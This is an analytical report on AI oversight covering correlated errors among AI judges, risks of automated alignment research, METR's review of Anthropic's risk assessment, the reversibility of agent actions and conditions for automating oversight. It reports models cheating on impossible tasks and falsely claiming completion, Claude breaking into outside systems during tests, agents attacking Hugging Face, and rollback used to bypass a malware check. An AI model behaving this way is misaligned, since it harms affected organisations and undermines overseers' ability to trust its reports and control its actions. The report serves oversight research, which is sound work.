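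If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. They then fail together on 5.5% of questions instead of the 1% expected by chance. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

They then had nine models judge the answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 hard questions. The judges, which had no answer key, gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation is legitimate, since accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble accurate judges. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models,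 even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. It also rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong, so it underrates models that are better than itself. This second error matters for oversight whenever a weaker model has to judge a stronger one.

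Kim, Garg and colleagues also measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. In one set of 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second set, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

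Both teams found that more accurate models share more mistakes, even when the models come from different companies. Goel and colleagues saw this when they compared 130 models with others of similar ability from other developers. If this pattern continues, it will become harder to find AI reviewers that make different mistakes as the reviewers improve.

None of these figures can go into the formula as *r*. The 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and the 0.84 measures how a judge's scores relate to similarity. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the researchers measured shared mistakes mainly on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from supervising an agent. A company can estimate *r* for its own reviewers by giving them the same prepared harmful actions and recording which ones each reviewer misses.

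### The argument about automated safety research

Shared mistakes could do the most damage in a safety assessment, where many studies inform one decision about whether to release a model. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce a convincing assessment that is disastrously wrong, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Their argument has six main premises, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

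The argument starts from the claim that people judge some safety research tasks badly. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, but nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and decide how much the results reveal. The evidence for the claim is mostly historical. Physicists long believed in the aether, an invisible medium that supposedly carried light, and psychologists have struggled to correct errors in their field because its theories are hard to test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that safety researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. The claim is convincing, although nobody has measured how often safety researchers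 misjudge their own results.

The second premise is that developers train AI agents to win human approval, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training removes 90% of those 80 and none of the other 20, which leaves 28 errors. Reviewers would miss 20 of the 28, or 71%, compared with 20% before training. A clean review is therefore weaker evidence than before that no errors remain. The number of missed errors stays the same in this example, but it would grow if the agent then produced ten times as much research.

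There is good evidence that agents sometimes aim for approval instead of correct work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished. AI agents also make more ordinary mistakes in real investigations. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to go through some 1,300 very long transcripts in a study of the attack on Hugging Face. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), these agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were overconfident. People noticed all of these failures, so it is still a conjecture that reviewed AI research contains more hidden errors than reviewed human research.

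The third premise, that AI mistakes look unfamiliar, has the least evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. But an odd mistake can also be easier to notice than a familiar one, and people whose blind spots differ from a model's make better partners for it. Whether unfamiliarity hurts or helps probably depends on whether the reviewer can follow the work at all. Bowkis and colleagues expect that future safety arguments may use concepts that no human understands.

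The experiments on shared mistakes support the fourth premise, that sharing training data and methods makes the agents' errors correlated. Human researchers also share methods and fashions, so the agents need to be compared with people. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which language models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for safety research.

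The fifth premise is that large volumes of research hide these links. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share an assumption, and a thousand papers form 499,500. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose a company starts with a 20% chance that the model is unsafe, and each favourable paper is twice as likely to appear if the model is safe. If the company treats the papers as independent, its estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 0.02%. If the papers amount to one piece of evidence, the estimate should fall only to 11%. With *r* = 0.2, they count as about 3.6 independent papers, and the chance is roughly 2%. Each paper's own findings could be correct, and the company could still underestimate the risk by a factor of 100 or more.

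The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that people would overlook the links in practice is a conjecture. An agent could also search a thousand papers for shared assumptions faster than a person, though it might miss assumptions it shares with the agents that wrote the papers.

In most fields, a hidden error eventually shows up when someone builds on it. The sixth premise is that safety research cannot rely on this, because the error might first show up as a catastrophe. The premise is convincing for models that could cause a catastrophe. Companies do learn from weaker models' failures, and Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their training after a wave of incidents in 2026. But a more capable model might fail in ways that weaker models never could.

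Evidence supports the premises about poor judgement, approval-seeking and correlation, but no one has yet directly tested the claim that people would miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

### Ways to make automated research more trustworthy

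One option is to train agents on tasks people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks people can't check. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent only learns to predict the results of bad tests. Researchers could look for this problem by giving agents real research projects that finished after the agents' training data ended, so the researchers know the right answer but the agents don't.

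Another option is scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. Many of them split a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AI agents argue for opposite answers until a human judge has to decide only one disputed step. This suits a chain of logic, in which one bad step invalidates the conclusion. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain judgements that depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods have no good way of recombining them. They suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring each study by how well it lets another agent predict the original findings. People would then have less to read and fewer links to trace.

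Using models from several companies is easier today. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a model family and 0.2 between families. A hundred checks by one family then count as 2.0 independent checks, while one check from each of five families gives a total of 2.8. Goel and colleagues also found that stronger models trained on weaker models' answers gained more on tasks where the two made less similar mistakes.

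But the benefit depends on the families' mistakes staying different. If the correlation between families rises to 0.4, the five checks count as only 1.9 independent checks, slightly worse than the hundred. The evidence on whether models from different companies make different mistakes is mixed. In the smaller of Kim, Garg and colleagues' two sets of models, a shared company raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points, less than half as much as a moderate rise in one model's accuracy. In the larger set, a shared company and a shared basic design each added about 7 points and mattered much more than accuracy. A company should therefore measure how its reviewers' mistakes overlap instead of assuming that models from different makers make different mistakes.

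Despite these problems, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the AI researcher Jan Leike have both proposed automating safety research, with plans similar to the one that Bowkis and colleagues criticise. In such a plan, each generation of agents helps to make the next one safe, and the steps stay small enough for the agents to manage. The main argument is that AI may improve faster than people working alone can study it, and a late answer may be as useless as a wrong one. Human research also contains hidden errors.

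This argument is strongest for work that is easier for people to check than to do, such as writing code and running experiments. It is weaker for the final weighing of evidence, where Bowkis and colleagues doubt that checking is any easier. A company could automate the first kind of work and leave the second to people, but the two overlap, because an agent that runs a routine test still chooses which behaviour to look for and how to present the result.

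A long series of handovers is also risky. If each of ten generations had an independent 95% chance of assessing the next one correctly, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. Correlation improves those odds, since a method that works once will probably work again, but it also means that later generations may repeat a flaw in the method instead of correcting it.

### METR's review of a real safety assessment

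People still write most safety assessments, but AI already contributes to them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the report's argument. The report rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) as low, whereas Anthropic had called it very low in February.

As one step in its argument, Anthropic concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It supports this with four weaker findings. Experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a look at how Anthropic trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, these findings can support the stronger conclusion, but only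 if they don't all fail for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine the evidence from both earlier and current models.

On 20 October, three outside researchers from METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

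A method provides little information if it would probably give the same answer whether the risk is high or low. Suppose Anthropic's method reports a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who starts with a 20% chance of high risk should lower it only to about 16% after a report of low risk.

METR's agreement is useful because it rests on different evidence, but it is not further support for Anthropic's view that the models are well aligned. METR (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict in May on the separate risk that models would automate research and development in some field with catastrophic results. It agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low, partly because of its own tests, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

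Reassurance based on models' limited capabilities lasts only until the models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The threshold does not measure whether a model could cause a catastrophe by itself, but crossing it suggests that the next assessment may have to depend more on evidence about alignment, which METR found weakest.

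Outside reviewers can also share a company's blind spots if they see only what the company shows them. The October review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. METR had much more access for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

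Preparing material for outside reviewers can expose mistakes that internal checks missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to find test sessions in which Claude might have reached the open internet. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in.

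Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this first scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that missed 30% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. These four may also be easier to find than most, since Anthropic had already found them in earlier scans. Anthropic could learn more by adding transcripts altered to include other kinds of break-in to the search, and by having another company's model review a sample of the 472 million transcripts that Claude did not review.

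## Which actions can be undone, and for how long

When every reviewer can overlook the same harmful action, adding reviewers will not stop it, and the damage depends on what people can still do afterwards. The formula for harm given earlier covers this with a single factor, the share of wrong actions that nobody can undo, but few actions are either fully reversible or fully irreversible. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky actions by AI agents, credits earlier research with establishing that reversibility is a matter of degree. Overseers also need to know how reversible their own actions are, since blocking a command or shutting down an agent can be a mistake.

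### Restoring, compensating and containing

An action's reversibility is how fully and quickly someone can bring about the situation that would have existed without it, and how much effort and money that takes. That situation is often different from the one just before the action. Suppose an agent deletes a rental firm's 1,000 bookings at noon, and the firm restores a copy from midnight. The copy lacks the 40 bookings that customers made that morning, so the firm has recovered 96% of the deleted bookings.

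People loosely call several different remedies undoing. Rollback restores a saved state. Compensation leaves the original action in place and offsets it with a new one, such as a refund for a wrong charge. It may be incomplete or hurt other people, as when exchanges cancelled trades after the 2010 flash crash. Containment only stops further harm. For example, cancelling a password that an agent has misused can end a data theft, but it does not recover the data already sent.

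Mixing up these remedies can cause new harm. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent transfers money, and the software that runs it then restores the agent to a state saved before the transfer. The agent no longer has a record of the payment, but the bank has already made it. When the agent tries again, it generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a separate transaction and pays again.

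To measure reversibility, let *R*(*t*, *c*) be the share of an action's effects that someone can reverse by starting *t* hours after it and spending *c*. An overseer needs to know the highest share anyone can reverse, how long before that share drops too low to be useful, and how much the reversal costs.

How long an action needs to stay reversible depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. Suppose a company notices half of its wrong deletions within a day, half of the rest the next day, and so on. It will notice 75% of them in time if it can restore deleted data for 48 hours, and about 99% if it can restore the data for a week.

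Developers of AI agents rarely publish figures for how long recovery should take or how much recent data it may lose. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found none. It calls rollback the most neglected capability in the work it covers, and it found that researchers have become better at detecting problems than at reversing their consequences.

### Four hard cases

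| Action | What people can recover | How long the chance lasts | What undoing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Everything up to the last backup | Until the backup expires | Often minutes or hours of work |
| Leaking a secret | Secrecy, if nobody has read it yet | Until somebody reads it | Removing every copy and replacing any passwords |
| Pausing an agent | Nearly everything, if it was between changes | Until a deadline passes or other systems move on | The delay, and repairs to half-finished work |
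| Publishing a model's weights | Control, if nobody has copied them yet | Until the first download | No payment can guarantee the return of every copy |

A file deletion is the easiest action to undo, provided that it cannot also destroy the backup. At PocketOS, a deletion did destroy the backup, because the data and the backup were on the same storage volume.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) gives an example of an automatic response to a leak, in which an agent that has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder must delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed there. This reverses the leak if nobody opened the folder first, and otherwise only contains it. Since people often cannot tell whether anyone opened it, it is safer to assume that somebody read the file. If the file contained a password, the company can then replace it, but there is no such remedy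 for a patient's medical history.

Pausing an agent at the wrong moment can do harm. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied sudden faults, which can leave the same kind of half-finished work as a badly timed pause. When a fault struck before the agent had changed anything, agents recovered in about 77% of the tasks they could normally do. When it struck halfway through a change, agents that just retried never recovered. Agents that first checked what had already happened recovered 26% of the time, and all of those successes came from one of the four tasks. An overseer who can wait a few seconds should therefore pause an agent between changes.

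Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Taking down the download page only slows the spread, because people who already have a copy can share it. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, because customers never receive the weights. A company that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can offer it this way first and publish the weights later, but once it has published them, it cannot go back to controlling who runs the model.

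### The value of keeping an option open

The economics paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the value of such flexibility in deciding whether to develop a wilderness. People can preserve it now and develop it later, but they cannot restore it after developing it. If they may learn more about its worth in the meantime, preservation has extra value, even for someone who does not mind risk. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only when the decision is irreversible and people are uncertain but may learn more.

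Suppose a monitor warns that an agent is stealing data, and such alarms are right 30% of the time. Shutting the agent down for good gains 100 if the alarm is right and loses 60 if it is wrong. A pause costs 5 and reveals the truth, after which the overseer shuts the agent down only if the alarm was right:

| Choice | Alarm right (30%) | Alarm wrong (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
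| Shut down for good | +100 | −60 | −12 |
| Pause, then decide | +95 | −5 | +25 |
| Pause, then decide, when the delay forfeits 90 | +5 | −5 | −2 |

In the third row, an immediate shutdown is worse than doing nothing, but pausing first is better. In the last row, the agent has already started other programs, which keep copying data while investigators look into the alarm. By the time they confirm it, a shutdown prevents only a tenth of the harm. Pausing is still better than an immediate shutdown, but slightly worse than doing nothing. Pausing and doing nothing break even when about 83 of the 100 is lost during the investigation.

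The best choice also depends on the alarm's precision. If the delay forfeits 10 of the 100, pausing is best when the precision is between about 6% and 79%. Below that range, false alarms are so common that even a pause wastes more than it saves. Above it, shutting the agent down immediately is better, because an investigation would rarely change the decision.

A pause is worth this much only if somebody uses it to investigate. If nobody does, the overseer loses 5 and learns nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the option value can never exceed the value of the information. In this example, knowing the truth is worth 30 on average, so no pause can be worth more. Hanemann also found that some conclusions change when people can commit partly, as overseers often can. For instance, they might stop an agent from changing files but let it keep reading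 them, which gives investigators time with less disruption than a full pause.

### Repair agents that can reverse their work

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of AI agents that repair cloud services under the rule that no repair may leave the system worse off. STRATUS scores how bad a fault is with a weighted sum of alerts, missed service targets and failed machines. It records the state of the system, runs up to 20 commands, and calculates the score again. If the score has risen, another agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. Otherwise, the repair stays. STRATUS refuses commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

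Therefore, no attempt or series of attempts ends with a worse score than it started with. But the rule does not limit the harm during an attempt. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bad repair doubles the score from 15 to 30, which customers would notice, before the undo brings it back to 15.

With OpenAI's model GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 simulated faults in one set of tests, compared with 6 for the best rival. It repaired 2 without retries and 3 with retries but no undo, so most of the benefit came from giving each new attempt a clean start. It also repaired 9 of 18 faults in a second set, but in eight of those problems it relied on simulated faults disappearing when it restarted the affected parts. A real configuration error would remain after a restart. The guarantee also assumes that the undo always works and that only one agent changes the system at a time. A repair that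 silently corrupts data might not raise the score, in which case STRATUS would keep it.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, try each repair in a simplified copy of the system first. Their tool, GuardedAct, simulates the repair using the last five minutes of measurements. It estimates the blast radius *B* from which services get worse, for how long, and how much traffic they carry. Each type of repair also has a fixed reversibility score *r*, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for a return to an earlier configuration. GuardedAct then calculates:

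rollback confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max)(1 − *r*)

Here *B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs being considered. GuardedAct carries out repairs that score at least 0.6 and refers the rest to a person. A restart with half the largest blast radius scores 0.55, so a person decides whether to carry it out.

Cai and colleagues ran 500 trials with five types of fault in one test application. When an AI model's repairs ran without any check, 25.6% of previously healthy services got worse. GuardedAct cut this to 5.2%, with a delay of about 8 seconds and a referral rate of 35%. However, its formula always gives a return to an earlier configuration a score of at least 0.9, so that repair goes ahead without review even if the simulation predicts widespread damage. The formula also compares repairs only with each other, so doubling every predicted blast radius changes none of the scores.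 Cai and colleagues warn that a repair aimed at the wrong service may look safe in the copy and run anyway.

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, built software that can repair a fault, wait for more evidence, call a person or deliberately do nothing, which is sometimes the best choice. It estimates how much of the system each repair could affect, the chance of reversing the repair within a time limit, and its own uncertainty. It rejects a repair that fails on any one of these, however well it does on the others. For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache may both have a 70% chance of success, but the restart affects far more services and is much harder to reverse.

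In a simulated ticket-booking system with 41 services, software that can refer decisions to people reduced the rate of failed or harmful repairs to 11.2%, from 18.3% with a standard set of instructions. It referred 36.5% of decisions, while the standard instructions referred none, so part of the gain came from human help. Its advantage was smaller over other methods that referred about as many cases, with a rate of 11.4% compared with 13.8% for the next best. The software chooses from a fixed list of 12 repairs and learned from the decisions of a simulated operator. It refers fewer cases when staff are busy, and only 2.8% under heavy load. This protects people from overload, but the software therefore acts alone most often in an alert storm, when its readings may be least reliable.

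A stricter approach limits what an agent can do. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) lets AI agents propose only seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service, limiting its traffic or adding capacity. Ordinary software checks each proposal before carrying it out. Every action must be safe to repeat, be exactly reversible, or come with a way to compensate for its effects. Anything irreversible needs a person's explicit approval.

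These agents caused no harm in 100 incidents covering five types of fault, whereas agents with unrestricted tools caused harm in 90% of 30 incidents. The test counted harm only when response times or error rates got more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds, so it would have missed shorter disruptions. With only 100 incidents, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3.6%. In a harsher simulation, the restricted agents caused harm in 24% of incidents, or 4% when another agent reviewed their plans. The safeguards also slowed recovery. Services that could restart themselves in 10 seconds took 23 seconds with the agents' help, and a fault that needs an action outside the seven kinds they are allowed has to wait for a person.

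Bindschaedler suggests combining such limits with the kind of undo that STRATUS uses. The limits block irreversible actions, and the undo reverses permitted actions that turn out badly.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, finds that the evidence for practices such as agent rollback comes mainly from test systems and code collections. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), who works on Microsoft's cloud network, gives one account from a working network. The agents he describes may take only reversible actions. They save each device's settings before a change and restore them automatically if later checks fail. He reports that fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary and that none of the unnecessary ones affected customers. But he does not give the number of repairs, so readers cannot tell how much evidence supports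 these results.

### Undoing actions in other people's systems

These repair agents work inside one organisation's systems, but agents also pay, order and send messages elsewhere. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose rollback infrastructure, meaning tools for voiding an agent's actions and a way for people to request a reversal. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies already take down posts. Chan and colleagues suggest that messaging services could also withdraw malicious instructions before they spread from agent to agent. Two users could also agree to reverse a deal between their agents if an independent monitor found that somebody had manipulated one of the agents.

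Sellers may resist letting buyers' agents cancel orders, because unpredictable cancellation rates make it hard to plan. Some harms also cannot be undone, such as an injury that an agent causes through a robot, even if the victim can receive compensation.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working information and its environment together, and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can learn from it. This does not recall a payment the agent has made, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any rule permitting an outside action must state how to compensate for it. According to the paper, this becomes difficult when several agents work at once, because reversing one agent's change can disturb another's. *ACRFence* lists an example from Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS used, in which an undo also reversed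 the work of unrelated agents.

### False confidence and careless action

An undo tool that nobody has tested may be worse than none, because people rely on it when they take risks. Suppose a company lets 20 wrong actions through each month, believing it can reverse 99% of them. It expects one lasting mistake every five months. If the tool works only 70% of the time, the company gets six lasting mistakes a month.

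Good performance on ordinary tasks is no evidence that an agent can recover from failures. Sah and colleagues also tested cases where an outside service makes a change but its confirmation gets lost. Two small models completed 84% of tasks normally, but recovered from the lost confirmation in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Two newer commercial models that simply retried recovered in 21%, and they made the same change twice in 58% of all trials. When every service recognised and ignored repeated requests, their recovery rate rose to 97%. The remedy was mostly in the services, so a company that tested only its agent would have missed it.

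Rollback can also create new security vulnerabilities. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of five agent frameworks in which restoring an earlier state let agents bypass a malware check and forward mail without permission.

Teams should practise undoing actions, and measure how much each drill recovers and how long it takes. A drill that deleted a copy of PocketOS's storage volume would have shown that this also deleted the backups. A few drills are not enough for high confidence, though. Twenty successful restorations in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. Drills should also include cases in which the undo tool itself breaks, since at AWS the fault in the address records also stopped the automation that should have repaired them.

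An undo that works well may also make people less careful, which Chan and colleagues call moral hazard. Developers may put less effort into oversight and users may watch their agents less closely if somebody else pays to clean up. Suppose a wrong action does $1,000 of damage and an undo recovers 80% of it, leaving $200. If people then let through more than five times as many wrong actions, the total damage is higher than it was without the undo.

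There seem to be no measurements of how strongly people react this way. STRATUS is designed to retry, and it retried at least five times on more than 30% of the problems in its first set of tests. Those failed attempts do little harm in a test system, but in a live one customers would suffer through each of them.

Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollback like insurance, with users paying a premium or part of each loss. This gives users a reason to be careful, but the agent doesn't pay. In Malik's system, the number of rollbacks helps determine how much an agent may do without approval, so a mistake counts against the agent even if the rollback fully reverses it. This could backfire if the agent decided when to roll back, because it could protect its record by leaving a bad repair in place. Malik's system avoids this by having separate checks trigger the rollback.

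## What should be required before oversight of AI is automated

Malik's cloud repair system lets an agent do more without approval if its repairs rarely need reversing. A rule like this is a gate, a condition that an organisation has to meet before it automates a step. Gates can keep automation from amplifying errors, but they also delay automation that might do better than tired people.

### The argument for gates

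The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Automated overseers will sometimes act on false findings.
2. At high speed, their wrong actions pile up before anyone notices.
3. The damage stays limited only if people catch the bad data early or can undo the actions.
4. Therefore, software should act automatically only if its data are good and people can undo what it does.

Automated overseers are known to act on false findings. For example, AWS's health check removed working machines, and Michigan's software accused thousands of honest people of fraud. But people also act on false findings, so these errors alone are no reason to be stricter with software than with people.

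Wrong actions pile up only when errors take a long time to notice. If Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks a command, the agent detects the block immediately and tries another way, and a person takes over after repeated blocks. But a welfare agency that sends wrong debt notices may not understand its mistake for years. The second premise therefore holds only for some kinds of oversight, depending on how many actions the software takes before somebody notices an error.

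The third premise is too strong, because a cap on the number of actions also limits the damage, as circuit breakers do in markets. Software that may shut down at most ten agents an hour can wrongly shut down no more than 80 in eight hours, however bad its data are. A cap does little to help if a single action can be disastrous.

It is also unclear from the premises why both good data and a way to undo actions should be required, if either would limit the damage. The best reason to require both is that neither is fully reliable. Suppose checks catch 90% of bad data before the software acts, and people can reverse 90% of the wrong actions that still occur. Each safeguard alone leaves 10% of the damage, but together they leave 1% if they fail independently. They may not, since one fault can cause an error and also disable its repair, as at AWS. For minor mistakes, requiring both safeguards may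 be wasteful.

Finally, the argument covers only the overseer's own actions, but the actions the overseer allows can matter more. An agent can easily retry a command that the classifier wrongly blocked, but a deletion that the classifier wrongly allowed may be permanent. People therefore need a way to undo the agent's actions as well as the overseer's.

With these corrections, the argument supports the more flexible conclusion that the less people can undo, the better the data have to be and the fewer actions software should take by itself.

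### Six conditions and how to measure them

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has published guidance for companies that use AI agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as one of the factors that determine how risky an agent is, and recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions. Lonkar's *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a narrower proposal for agents that change their own instructions, memory or tools.

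Neither was written as a set of rules for AI overseers, so some of the conditions below are inferences from the failures and experiments described earlier:

| Condition | How to measure it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Known error rates at the real base rate | Count false alarms in ordinary work and misses among planted harmful cases | Inference from Anthropic's tests and Michigan's fraud findings |
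| Data rechecked at the moment of action | Change a record after the decision and count how often the action still goes ahead | Inference from the AWS outage |
| Evidence that the overseen system cannot alter | Give testers the agent's permissions and count how often they manage to change the logs or scores | Inference from the agents that attacked Hugging Face |
| A rehearsed undo | Measure how much each drill recovers and how long it takes | Lonkar recommends a tested recovery procedure |
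| A rate limit | Calculate the most damage the software could do before somebody steps in | IMDA recommends rate limits; the calculation is an inference |
| A fallback that people can handle | Compare the hours of referred work with the hours available, and plant harmful cases among the referrals | IMDA recommends audits of human reviewers; the planted cases are an inference |

A company can measure false alarms by running the overseer silently beside its existing process for a few weeks and checking what it would have blocked. Misses are harder to measure because harmful cases are rare, so the company has to plant some. An overseer that catches all of 60 planted cases probably misses fewer than 5% of cases like them, but it may do much worse on other kinds. The two error rates and the real base rate of harmful cases together give the overseer's precision.

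Some companies already recheck their data before acting. Anthropic's classifier now receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code. It also checks whether the agent is sending code to a public or private destination. Cyber Sierra, a Singaporean company in one of IMDA's case studies, found that its agents were answering security questionnaires from expired documents. It recorded each document's version and expiry date so that ordinary software could supply only current ones. Rechecking would not have helped in Minab, because the military database itself held the outdated label.

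A company can protect the evidence by keeping it on a system that the agent cannot reach. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Every action goes through separate protected hardware, which blocks anything outside the limits for that month's payments and records each step in a log that the agent cannot change. IMDA publishes this as the company's own account and gives no failure rates. Such a log does not stop a model from behaving better when it recognises a test.

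Drills help only with actions people can reverse. Lonkar adds that organisations should identify the actions they cannot reverse before they switch the agent on, and control those actions more strictly.

A rate limit lets a company calculate its worst case without trusting the overseer's error rate. The formula is the earlier one for harm, with every action assumed to be wrong:

most lasting damage = actions allowed per hour × hours until somebody steps in × cost per wrong action × share that nobody can undo

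Suppose software can shut down at most 20 agents an hour, someone will step in within three hours, and each wrong shutdown costs $500, a fifth of it unrecoverable. Wrong shutdowns can then cause at most 20 × 3 × $500 × 0.2 = $6,000 in unrecoverable losses. This excludes harm from real problems that the software misses or can't stop because it has reached its shutdown limit.

IMDA suggests tracking how often the people who handle referred cases reject an agent's action and how long they take to answer. Few rejections and quick answers may mean that these reviewers have approval fatigue or that the agent rarely makes mistakes, and planted cases can be used to tell which. IMDA also recommends that software refuse an action when nobody is available to approve it. Anthropic follows a similar rule when Claude Code runs without a user present, and ends the session after repeated blocks.

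Referring more cases to people does not guarantee better results. Dai and colleagues tested a method that referred about half of its decisions, yet it had a higher rate of failed or harmful repairs than their own software, which referred fewer cases but chose them better.

### Four tasks with different answers

Dayos, another company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles 60% of the requests by itself, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

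This method is sensible, but Dayos may have overestimated how reversible some actions are. It classes access requests as fully reversible and checks a sample of them biweekly. If the agent gives the wrong person access to confidential files, that person may have days to copy them, and withdrawing access won't undo the copying.

The same kind of sorting works for the oversight of AI. The recommendations in this table are inferences from the six conditions:

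| Task | Result of a wrong action | Can people undo it? | Hardest condition | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one agent command | The agent usually tries another way | Yes, almost at once | Known miss rate on ambiguous commands | Automate blocking, but ask a person before changes that nobody can undo |
| Pause a whole fleet of agents | All work stops, some of it half-finished | Mostly, at a cost | High enough precision, since real emergencies are rare | Automate a short, partial pause and let a person decide on the rest |
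| Train a model on a monitor's verdicts | The model learns the monitor's mistakes | Yes, if the developer notices and has kept the old version | Evidence that the model cannot learn to satisfy | Allow it only with a separate check that plays no part in training |
| Approve a model for release | A dangerous model reaches the public | Partly, but hardly at all once others have the weights | Known error rates | Leave the decision to people |

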